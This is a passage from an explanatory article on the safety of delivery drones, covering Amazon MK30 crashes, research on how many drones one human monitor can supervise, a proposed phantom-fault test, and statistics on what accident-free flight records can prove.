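Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from height h takes this long to reach the ground, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared:

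*t = √(2h / g)*

A drone falling from 66 metres would hit the ground in 3.7 seconds, and one falling from 56 metres in 3.4. Air resistance would lengthen the fall slightly. In the illustrative budget, the monitor notices a problem 5 seconds after it begins, by which time either drone would have hit the ground. Even with an instant radio link, the budget would total 10 seconds.

It's also unclear which command would have helped. Ordering the drone to land would have done nothing if its software had already registered a landing. The monitor would have needed a command to restart the motors in the air, and the drone would have needed enough height to recover.

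The monitor had more time to save the second drone, because four minutes passed between the crashes, but choosing a command would still have been difficult. Drones that run the same software may share a fault, so a crash should make the monitor doubt the rest of the fleet. The cautious response is usually to bring the other drones down, but the first drone failed as it was preparing to land. If the fault affected every landing, an order to land could have caused the second crash. Holding the second drone in the air would have given the crew time to think, at least until its battery ran low.

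Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a physical check that the MK30 lacks. Two metal prongs on its underside, called squat switches, were pushed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the software confirmed a landing only if at least two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, indicated one. If both switches worked, a false lidar reading in the air would not have been enough to confirm a landing.

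Three people familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that a backup sensor like this might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting "misleading", and its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the drone now used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. The FAA approved changes to the height-sensing systems in March 2025.

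The critics are probably right about this particular fault, since neither rain nor a change to the lidar software would push in a metal prong. But Amazon is right that squat switches are not the only solution. GPS or air pressure could also have contradicted a lidar reading that was wrong by more than 50 metres. The second measurement has to be independent, so that whatever causes an error in one sensor doesn't also cause one in the other. Kudrna declined to describe how the new systems work, so outsiders can't judge whether they are independent.

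Amazon also found that dust at its Phoenix-area site could interfere with the sensors and, in rare cases, cause wrong height readings. FLYING reports that the company paused deliveries from January to April 2025 to deal with this. An independent check would need to work in dust as well as rain.

A third accident at Pendleton, in February 2025, happened during a test of the MK30's emergency landing. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the crew had put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

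The NTSB attributed the accident to the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. Avoiding one hazard had brought the drone down onto another. Cutting the motors while the drone sat beside the cart might have prevented the final crash, but in December doing so destroyed both drones. A monitor who can stop the motors would therefore have to know whether the drone was on the ground, and at Pendleton the height reading had failed.

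### Cables over back gardens

Later accidents involved obstacles that were too thin or too close for a distant monitor to deal with. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden, then made a controlled emergency landing with damaged propellers. FLYING reports that the NTSB chose not to investigate because the event fell below its threshold.

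Almost exactly a year later, another MK30 had a similar accident near Detroit. On 20 November 2026, the drone delivered a package, hit a cable as it climbed and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. It came down on a neighbour's roof and became tangled in power lines. Amazon said nobody was hurt. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the FAA and the NTSB are investigating.

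The customer saw the accident coming. "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire," the customer said, according to *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026). The person who could stop the drone may not have seen the cable, and the customer, who had the best view of the danger, had no way to intervene.

A remote monitor could use a live camera picture to spot a thin cable only if the picture were sharp enough to show it and the monitor were looking at that drone at that moment. The monitor would also have to react very quickly, because a drone climbing at 3 metres per second reaches a cable 3 metres above it in one second. A stop button in the customer's app would not depend on a distant monitor seeing the cable, but few customers could find and press it in a second.

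The drone itself is better placed to prevent this accident. It could check for obstacles overhead before climbing and keep hovering if it detected any. It could also climb back along the path it had just descended, where it had met no cable, but that would work only if it could hold its position precisely in wind.

Some accidents do not yet fit any of these patterns. AIAA's *Prime Air Drone Falls in Residential Area During Texas Test Operations* (2026) reports that an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, on 4 February 2026 and broke apart. Without knowing whether the drone had drifted, lost power or followed a faulty route, nobody can tell whether a monitor could have helped.

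### Better information or an automatic safeguard

Whether to inform the monitor or automate the response depends mainly on how quickly the danger causes harm. If it does so before the monitor can respond, better displays and training can't help. If the monitor has enough time, the choice depends on whether software could recognise the danger reliably or a person's judgement is needed.

| Failure | Time available | Most useful remedy |
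|---|---|---|
| A new crane stands on a route | Minutes to hours | Tell the monitor, through scans and reports from building sites |
| A crowd gathers at the delivery address | Minutes | Tell the monitor, through local news or police notices |
| A drone goes silent and others are due to follow | Minutes | Block launches automatically |
| The software registers a landing in mid-air | Less than 4 seconds | Check height on board with an independent sensor |
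| A cable hangs above a drone that is about to climb | About a second once it climbs | Look for obstacles on board before climbing |

Someone still has to decide when to lift an automatic block on launches. A person can do this well because the drones are on the ground and a ten-minute delay does no harm. The monitor can phone the building site or send someone to look for the missing drone. But blocking launches has to happen promptly every time, even when the monitor is busy with another aircraft.

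Automatic safeguards can also cause harm. If a height check wrongly registers a drone on the landing pad as airborne, the propellers keep spinning while staff walk up to it. The company would have to test for that fault too, and a monitor could warn the staff in time only if the screen showed that the motors were still running.

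## Experiments with people supervising many drones

Using the intervention formula requires an estimate of how often monitors notice a failure. Psychologists began measuring this kind of monitoring in the 1940s, and their experiments suggest that people often miss failures when they are rare. Drone researchers have mostly studied how many aircraft one person can supervise, and their estimates range from three or four to more than seventy.

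### How people miss what they are watching for

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators seemed to miss more signals as a watch went on. Mackworth had people watch a dial whose pointer moved one step every second. About twelve times each half hour, it jumped two steps, and they had to report it. According to the National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

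Drone failures are rarer than Mackworth's double jumps, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did, because they had become used to answering "no".

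Overreliance on automation arises instead because the person has good reason to look elsewhere. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people three jobs in a simple flight simulator: keeping a marker on target, managing fuel and checking engine gauges. Software also checked the gauges but missed some faults, which the person was supposed to catch. When the software's reliability stayed constant, people caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes, they caught about 82%. People who had only the gauges to watch did well in both conditions.

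Even the better software in that experiment missed one fault in eight, so people had regular reminders that it could fail. Someone monitoring a delivery drone that flies for months without trouble gets far fewer reminders. Overreliance also contributed to Patriot missile crews shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003, as the section on armed drones describes.

A person monitoring a system may pay attention and still not understand what is happening. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make decisions about driving routes with help from an expert system, at five levels of automation. The system then failed, and people had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation decided more slowly and understood the situation less well, although they perceived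 the basic facts about as well as the others.

Interruptions can have a similar effect. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision (DRACO)*, cite a 2014 experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues in which students watched videos of one, two or three vehicles. Interrupted students scored lower on comprehension, but not significantly lower on perception. After an interruption, someone monitoring drones could know where every aircraft is without realising that one is heading the wrong way.

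### The Oregon State University-Wing study

Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University ran their study with Wing to see whether fleet size affects the supervising pilot. They expected no effect. Seven Wing pilots took part, but a wrong simulator setting spoiled one pilot's results. The other six had been in the job for 18 months on average.

Each pilot worked two simulated one-hour shifts on the same day. In the first shift, three of the pilots had an average of 27 drones in the air, flying from 10 launch sites, and the other three had an average of 31, flying from 24 sites. In the second shift, all six pilots had an average of 76 drones from 24 sites. The drones served a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. One monitor showed the drones and the airport weather, and another showed crewed aircraft and a chat channel.

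Every shift had six ten-minute blocks in the same order:

1. normal flying
2. an encounter with one crewed aircraft
3. normal flying
4. encounters with two crewed aircraft, which overlapped for part of the time
5. normal flying
6. a change in the weather

The pilots had to track the crewed aircraft, but the researchers designed the encounters so that they didn't require a pause, whereas the weather change did.

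**Workload.** The team predicted each pilot's workload with a model in which every extra drone adds less work than the one before:

*w = a × (1 + r ln n)*

Here w is the workload, n is the number of drones, a is the workload of watching one drone, and r sets how quickly the workload grows. The team set r to 0.5, so going from 29 drones to 76 raises the workload by 18%, compared with about 160% if each drone added the same amount. The model still predicted workloads of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, on a scale where 60 or more counts as overload.

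The pilots wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity, and software turned these signals into a workload estimate from 0 to 100. The average estimates were 28.5 with 27 drones, 29.4 with 31 and 29.2 with 76. All three are in the normal range of 20 to 59, though the estimates sometimes fell into the underload range. The pilots rated their own workload lower in the second shift than in the first.

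Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that adding drones harms a pilot's performance. The measurements are evidence against the overload that the model predicted. But every pilot had the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice at the same tasks, which could have hidden any harm from the extra drones. A fairer comparison would have given half of the pilots the larger fleet first.

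**Awareness.** In each block, the researchers asked the pilots which aircraft they considered most erratic, whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes, and whether they expected its operability to change in the next two minutes. The pilots answered 93% of the questions correctly in the first shift and 96% in the second.

These scores are less impressive than they look because many of the questions were easy. When no encounter was under way, naming any crewed aircraft on the display counted as correct, and the right answer to the other two questions was usually "no". A pilot could have missed every encounter and the weather change, named an irrelevant aircraft each time, answered "no" to the other questions, and still got at least 14 of the 18 questions in a shift right, or 78%.

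The pilots gave twelve wrong answers, three during the double encounters and nine after the weather change. In the first shift, four of the six pilots had not paused launches when the researchers questioned them more than two minutes after the change, and three still gave a wrong answer more than five minutes after it. In a real shift, drones would have kept launching in a 22-knot wind. Most of the pilots had been told roughly when the weather update would come.

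The pilots did much better at this in the second shift, after they had seen one weather change. The first shift is therefore the better guide to how they would handle a surprise, but six people are too few to give a useful rate. If two of six pilots act in time, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such pilots who would do so is about 4% to 78%.

Eye trackers showed that the pilots spent 57% of their viewing time on the map of crewed aircraft and 19% on the display of Wing's drones. In the shift with the larger fleet, each pilot looked at the drone display for about 574 seconds. Spread evenly over 76 drones, that is 7.5 seconds per drone in an hour, or just over a second for a ten-minute flight. Focusing on crewed aircraft was sensible, because the instructions told pilots to pause for them, but a drone flying oddly would have had very little of the pilots' attention.

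However, the researchers never made a drone fly oddly. Wing's pilots meet all of the tested events in ordinary shifts. The study also left out the "land now" command, which pilots rarely use, so the only decision was whether to pause launches for the whole fleet. The results are decent evidence that a trained pilot can watch for crewed aircraft above a large fleet that is working normally. They don't show whether the pilot would notice one drone flying oddly among 76 and choose the right command for it.

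Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary factors they did expect to matter, such as the size and geography of the area. NASA's m:N Working Group (2025) heard a presentation of the study in July 2025 that still included only first-phase results. No second-phase results appear to be public.

### Studies that point to smaller fleets

Two of the same researchers, Adams and Sanchez, also led a study in which pilots ran into difficulty with only four aircraft. According to Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025), certified pilots supervised four large uncrewed aircraft dropping water or retardant on a simulated wildfire. The pilots took spoken orders from an "air boss", repeated each order over the radio, listened to the pilots of crewed aircraft and rerouted their own aircraft to avoid collisions.

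The pilots supervised all four aircraft successfully, even in complex situations. Their performance got worse when other aircraft intruded, especially when two came in at once from distant places. The university's article gives no figures, so the drop could be slight or serious. The contrast with the Wing study is still informative, because Wing's pilots also faced two intruders at once but only had to watch them.

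NASA researchers measured such a drop in detail. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-UAS HITL*, tested 15 pilots with one, three and five simulated aircraft similar to the Reaper, a large military drone. The pilots could work with only one aircraft at a time, and an alarm warned them when any of their aircraft was getting too close to another. The researchers timed how long the pilots took to send the first avoiding command:

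| Situation | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conflict, involving the aircraft the pilot had selected | 12.3 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| One conflict, involving another aircraft | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Two conflicts at once, for the aircraft not selected | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Most urgent alarms, all conflicts | 8.6 s | 10.1 s | 11.2 s |

Adding a second simultaneous conflict delayed the pilots much more than adding two aircraft did. The illustrative time budget for a remote monitor allowed 7 seconds to notice a problem and send a command, but these pilots took longer even with one aircraft and an urgent alarm.

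The pilots' mistakes still led to only three losses of the required separation between aircraft, one with three aircraft and two with five. But the rest of their work suffered. On average, pilots kept an aircraft circling over a target 16 seconds too long when they had one aircraft and 211 seconds too long when they had five. Their workload ratings more than doubled between one aircraft and five, and one pilot called five "definitely the workload max".

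The researchers removed one pilot's data because that pilot was exceptionally slow and lost separation unusually often. This makes the averages more typical, but an assessor should want those results included, because a company's slowest monitor will also supervise drones.

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that pilots' awareness fell as the fleet grew. Six experienced pilots wore mixed-reality headsets and supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pilots' awareness of the drones' status averaged 0.86 with 5 drones, 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15.

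Total output still rose with fleet size, from about 198 inspection points with 5 drones to 382 with 10 and 482 with 15. These totals are the average number of points per drone multiplied by the number of drones. A company that measured only output would choose 15 drones, the fleet size at which pilots knew the least about their drones. One pilot said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it" and that they would fly 15 only in a simulator.

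### The evidence for a limit of four, and for three

The often-repeated limit of about four aircraft has a weaker basis. Aerospace America, a magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, reported on a paper that researchers from NASA's Langley Research Center presented in January 2026. The researchers had flown five drones at once, but each supervisor watched only one. They then ran simulations in which supervisors monitored several aircraft and gave feedback. For ten aircraft, they used still pictures of a possible display, and the supervisors worried about how much information it showed.

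The paper concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display. A consultant in the audience summarised this as more than four aircraft being problematic. Michael Politowicz, one of the paper's authors, told the magazine that the results may not apply to every kind of drone operation. By July, Brinkmann was describing the work as NASA findings that monitoring more than four aircraft could overwhelm one person. People's reactions to a still picture are useful for designing a display, but they can't show how many failures those people would miss.

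The July article was about a simulation by NASA and Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary that is developing a pilotless air taxi. Over four days, Wisk's supervisors each managed up to three simulated aircraft on routes between two airports in the San Francisco Bay Area, while talking to air traffic controllers. In some scenarios, one supervisor had to handle more than one emergency at a time. Wisk (2026) calls the result proof that one supervisor can manage several flights "safely and efficiently".

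Wisk says its measurements included response times, situation awareness and workload, but its announcement gives no results. The company also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it simulated. Wisk plans to have each supervisor oversee three aircraft, so it has a stake in the results. The emergencies make this test more demanding than Wing's, and the figures would be valuable.

NASA's interruption study should eventually help to explain such results. Chancey and Politowicz planned to have 30 drone operators and pilots watch ten-minute recordings of two or four air taxis. A memory task would interrupt them, with interruptions of varying length and frequency, and they would then answer questions about the traffic. The study examines how much supervisors know about the other aircraft while one takes up all their attention. When Chancey and Politowicz described the design in October 2024,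 they had tested eight people and had no findings to present.

### Why the answers differ

The studies gave people very different jobs:

| Study | Drones per person | How the person learned of a problem | What the person had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | 27–31, then 76 | By noticing it on a display | Decide whether to pause all launches |
| Oregon State University | 4 | By noticing it while using the radio | Reroute individual aircraft |
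| Rorie and colleagues | 1, 3 and 5 | From an alarm | Steer individual aircraft |
| Xu and colleagues | 5, 10 and 15 | From alerts and the display | Fly or reroute individual drones |

Pausing 76 drones takes a Wing pilot the same effort as pausing 30. In the other studies, the pilot had to deal with aircraft one by one, so more aircraft could mean more work. According to the m:N Working Group's summary, the Oregon State team gave a similar explanation, that the amount of communication a task required increased workload more than the number of aircraft did.

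A simple calculation shows how far apart the answers can be without anyone being wrong. Let each drone need a person's help λ times an hour, for s hours each time. With N drones, the person is busy for a fraction N × λ × s of the shift. Chancey and Politowicz cite work by Cummings and Guerlain suggesting that performance drops noticeably when people are busy more than 70% of the time. That gives a limit of:

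*N = 0.7 / (λ × s)*

If an inspection drone needs 30 seconds of help every five minutes, it takes up 10% of the person's time, and the limit is seven drones. If a delivery drone needs one minute of help every ten flight hours, the limit is 420. Much of the disagreement over how many drones one person can supervise therefore comes from differences in how often the drones need help.

The limit of 420 would be unsafe in practice because it assumes that calls for help are evenly spread over time. A storm or a faulty software update can affect the whole fleet in the same minute, and the table above shows how a second simultaneous problem affects response times. The formula also counts only the problems that somebody notices, so it leaves out a drone that drifts off course without an alert until the monitor sees it.

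For the same reason, the Wing study may understate the effect of a larger fleet. Its pilots faced the same number of crewed aircraft and weather changes with 76 drones as with about 30. Real faults arise in individual drones, so the larger fleet would have about two and a half times as many. Xu and colleagues simulated this by making GPS errors more frequent as the fleet grew.

The conclusions also depend on what is measured. Rorie's pilots reported a much higher workload with five aircraft but still kept them apart. Wing's pilots had a comfortable workload, but most were slow to act on the first weather change. Workload measurements can reveal overload, but a person monitoring drones may feel relaxed while overlooking a fault.

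Earlier research has the same gap. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), by ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, reviewed about 100 papers on people supervising several vehicles. Few of them measured safety outcomes such as collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations. Many relied on participants' own ratings of their workload, trust and awareness, and none tested people in real flights resembling the planned operations. ASSURE had intended to run a simulation with human participants, but the revised project plan replaced it with more computer modelling.

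A universal limit on drones per person would therefore make little sense. Under the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, the manufacturer's manual would state the limit for each system. This is a better approach if the manufacturer bases the limit on the right measurement. When a safety case relies on a human monitor, the manufacturer needs to measure how often ordinary staff notice a fault they have no reason to expect.

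### A test with unannounced faults

The main difficulty is keeping the faults rare. If every simulated shift contains five faults, people will look for them, and Wolfe's experiment suggests that they will find many more than they would in ordinary work. Airport security deals with this problem by using software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it.

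A drone company could do the same with a phantom drone. During an ordinary working day, software adds one extra drone to the monitor's display. It flies normally for a while and then develops a fault, such as a slow drift off its route. It sets off an alert only if a real drone with that fault would. Commands the monitor sends to the phantom stay within the test software. If the monitor pauses the whole fleet, the software immediately displays a message that the drone was a phantom, so that deliveries can resume. If a real alert arrives, the software removes the phantom immediately.

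The company counts a success only if the monitor sends a helpful command before the phantom would have caused harm. It should also count how often monitors pause or land healthy drones during ordinary work, because otherwise a monitor who stopped every drone would get a perfect score.

Each phantom gives one yes-or-no result, so the test needs a lot of them. These numbers assume 95% confidence and independent results:

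| What the company wants to establish | Phantom faults needed |
|---|---|
| The success rate to within 10 percentage points, if it is about 80% | 62 |
| The success rate to within 5 percentage points, if it is about 80% | 246 |
| A success rate above 90%, allowing no misses | 29 |
| A success rate above 90%, allowing up to 11 misses | 180 |
| Whether a larger fleet cuts the success rate from 90% to 80% (with an 80% chance of detecting the drop) | About 200 for each fleet size |

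The test with 29 faults is short, but most good teams would fail it. Monitors whose true success rate is 95% have only a 23% chance of getting through 29 faults without a miss. They would pass a test with 180 faults and 11 permitted misses about 81% of the time, while monitors whose true rate is only 90% would pass it less than 5% of the time.

Results from the same person are not fully independent, because some people are more observant than others. If each monitor gets m phantoms and the correlation between one person's results is c, the company has to multiply the number of faults by 1 + (m − 1) × c. With four phantoms each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the company needs 288 faults instead of 180.

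That would take 72 monitors, each shown four phantoms. If each monitor works 200 shifts a year and a phantom appears in one shift out of fifty, the test takes a year. Smaller companies could pool their results if they use the same drones, displays and procedures. Even at one in fifty shifts, phantoms may appear more often than the real fault, so the true success rate could be somewhat lower than the measured one.

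Each kind of fault needs its own 288 phantoms, because a monitor who is good at spotting drift may be poor at spotting a drone that has stopped sending data. The company should start with the faults that its safety case relies on a person to handle. It would learn little from phantoms whose motors cut out mid-air, since the Pendleton drones hit the ground before anyone could have responded.

A smaller simulator study could then investigate why monitors miss a particular fault. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, measured how long pilots' eyes took to reach a drone after a question about its location. An eye tracker could similarly record whether a monitor looked at the faulty drone. If the monitor never looked, the display needs to draw attention to it. If the monitor looked and did nothing,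 a brighter symbol is unlikely to help, and the display may need to show the planned route beside the actual one.

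## What accident-free flights prove

Operators usually support safety claims by citing how many flights they have completed without an accident. A clean record is valuable evidence because it comes from flights with real wind, obstacles and staff. How much it proves depends on its length, the conditions it covers and what the operator counted as a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drone fails on each flight with an unknown probability p, and flights are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The probability of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

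*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So n × p is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

*p ≈ 3 / n*

After 3,000 flights without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 flights. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that many flights. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 flights are too few to show that.

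To show with 95% confidence that a fleet has fewer than one failure per million flight hours, an operator needs about 3 million hours without a failure. A hundred drones flying eight hours a day fly 292,000 hours a year, so they would need about ten years. A single failure in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

This is why the FAA's durability tests require more hours for drones that will fly over more people. If ten times as many people live below, each failure is likely to hurt ten times as many. The failure rate then has to be ten times lower to keep the harm the same, and demonstrating that rate takes ten times as many flight hours without a failure.

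### The classic argument against relying on tests

In the early 1990s, safety engineers used this kind of arithmetic to argue that nobody could measure the reliability of the most critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* made this argument about software whose failure would kill people. The usual target for airliners is about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that takes 3 billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft.

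The two NASA researchers also rejected two shortcuts. The first, extrapolating from the way software improves as engineers fix its faults, still needed far too much testing. The second, running several separately written programs side by side, helps a great deal if the programs fail independently, but testing can't establish independence at such low failure rates either.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993, and added that other evidence, such as a careful development process, was too weak to fill the gap. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone could justify scientifically "relatively modest".

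Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without one to show it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

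These arguments are sound for a test record considered alone. They are less discouraging for drones, because demonstrating a target of one failure per million hours takes a thousandth of the flight hours that the airliner target requires, which makes the task slow but possible.

### Counting what was known before the flights

Before its first flight, a company usually has some evidence of a drone's reliability from simulations, laboratory tests and perhaps a simple backup system that engineers have checked thoroughly. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the flight record, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, specified before flying begins. Hardly anyone can justify such a distribution, and when no failures have occurred, the choice of distribution can largely determine the result.

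Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the design goal. The method then considers every distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. For a clean record of n miles or hours, the confidence that the failure rate is below a limit p is:

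*confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]*

Here ε is the design goal and θ is the prior confidence that the design meets it. The least favourable distribution puts all the remaining belief just above the limit, because a system that barely exceeds the limit takes the longest to detect.

In the self-driving example, the design goal was a car 100 times safer than a human driver. With 90% prior confidence that the car met this goal, 69 million fatality-free miles were enough to show that it was at least as safe as a human, compared with RAND's 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rose to 476 million.

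The same formula gives these results for a drone fleet with a limit of one failure per million hours and a design goal of one per 100 million:

| Prior confidence in the design goal | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence | Time for 100 drones flying eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 million | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 10 years |
| 10% | 5.2 million | 18 years |

The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Those records may exist for a simple parachute trigger, but there are few systems comparable to software that learned to recognise landing sites from pictures. A company would also be tempted to choose the number that saved it seven years of flying.

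Failures also increase the required mileage more under this method. In an example with 43 deaths, it required about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the classical calculation. Strigini, who had helped make the original case against relying on tests, co-developed the new method, and he and his colleagues accept that some targets will remain too demanding to verify.

### A rare condition inside a good average

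Suppose a company has made 100,000 flights without an accident. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% on its overall accident rate, or about one flight in 33,000. If only 0.1% of those flights, or 100, were in freezing drizzle, the upper bound on the accident rate in freezing drizzle is 3%.

The two figures are consistent, because a 3% failure rate in 0.1% of flights adds only 0.003% to the average. But if the company expands to a city where the same drone meets freezing drizzle on 10% of flights, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, a hundred times the old bound.

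The company can calculate this only if it recorded the weather on each flight. Without those records, 100,000 flights provide much weaker evidence.

### Reweighting a record for a new place

An assessor can adjust an old record to a new mix of conditions. Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the cat and dog results to match the real proportions.

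Each drone flight's weight is the share of flights of its kind in the new place divided by their share in the old record. If 1% of the old flights were in rain and 20% of the new ones will be, each rainy flight gets a weight of 20 and each dry flight a weight of about 0.81.

Relying heavily on a few flights makes the estimate less certain. The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted flights that would give the same precision. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, define it as a share of the original sample, where w is the weight of each flight:

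*effective share = (Σw)² / (n × Σw²)*

In the rain example, the share is 21.5%, so 100,000 flights count as about 21,500. If darkness also rises from 1% to 20% of flights, independently of rain, the share drops to 4.6%. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that, in large samples, adding more factors can lower the share but never raise it.

Even this is too generous for a record without failures, because all the failures the company hasn't yet seen might happen in rain. After 1,000 failure-free flights in rain, the failure rate in rain could still be as high as 0.3%. With rain on 20% of flights, the overall rate could be as high as 0.06%, the same bound that only 5,000 failure-free flights in the new city would give.

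The calculation can also be used to choose which flights to make next. Another 1,000 accident-free flights in the rain would halve the bound, but the same number in dry weather would barely change it. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a similar scheme, which estimates the risk for each class of conditions separately and recalculates the total when the mix of conditions changes.

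Reweighting fails for a condition that never occurred in the old record, because there are no flights to weight. It also assumes that the drone behaves the same way whenever the recorded conditions are the same. This may be false if the log records only "rain", which could mean a downpour or a drizzle.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes another way to give old evidence partial credit. In its example, a self-driving car that has operated in winter will now operate in summer, when difficult situations drop from 14% of the total to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, so 1,000 clean situations from winter count for as much as about 120 from summer.

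That is a small gain for a move to easier conditions. A company moving from summer to winter couldn't use the argument at all, because it would have no reason to believe that winter conditions were at least as easy.

### Flights that share a fault

The rule of three applies only if each flight is an independent test, but drones in one fleet run the same software and often fly in the same weather. The two drones that cut their motors at Pendleton crashed four minutes apart, after the same software change.

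A fault might bring down drones only in certain weather, which occurs on one day in a hundred. If a company flies 500 times a day for 200 days without an accident, its 100,000 flights have covered only 200 days of weather. There is a 13% chance that none of those days had the weather that triggers the fault, whereas 100,000 independent tests would almost certainly have revealed it.

Statisticians can include this kind of dependence in the model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown, the probability that a test fails when the previous one failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when an assessor merely doubts that results are independent, the guaranteed confidence in the software rises at first as failure-free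 results accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero.

A very long run without failures could mean that the software is good, or that easy conditions tend to persist. The longer the run, the more seriously a cautious assessor has to take the second explanation. More flights on the same routes in the same season cannot show which explanation is right, so the company needs flights in different places and seasons. It should also report how many separate days and storms its record covers.

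### Flights on an older version of the software

Strictly, the count of clean hours resets to zero whenever the software changes. If the hundred-drone fleet gets an update every month, each version flies for only about 24,000 hours. The company could never demonstrate a failure rate lower than one in about 8,000 hours, however many years it flew.

To carry old hours forward, the company has to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much depends on that belief. The old version of their self-driving car has 69 million clean miles, which is just enough to meet the limit:

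| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version originally needed. Confidence that the old version met a demanding design goal started at 90%, whereas the new version has only an 80% chance of being no worse than the old one. A company in this position may do better to verify the new version thoroughly and make a new case for it.

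More accident-free miles on the old version reduce the miles required of the new one only up to a point, after which the requirement starts to rise again. This is because a very long clean record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, so the new one could more easily be worse.

A long history of improvement is not enough to show that a new update is safe. Zhao and colleagues point out that the failure rate can fall overall even if some updates made things worse, and that a forecast based on the trend would not reveal a bad update until the next failure. Better evidence would come from replaying old flights, particularly difficult ones, through the new software and from releasing the update to a few drones first.

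### Rescued flights and near misses

If a monitor stops a drone that was about to hit a wall, the flight ends without an accident, but the drone's software has still failed. Leaving such flights out of the failure count makes the software look more reliable than it is.

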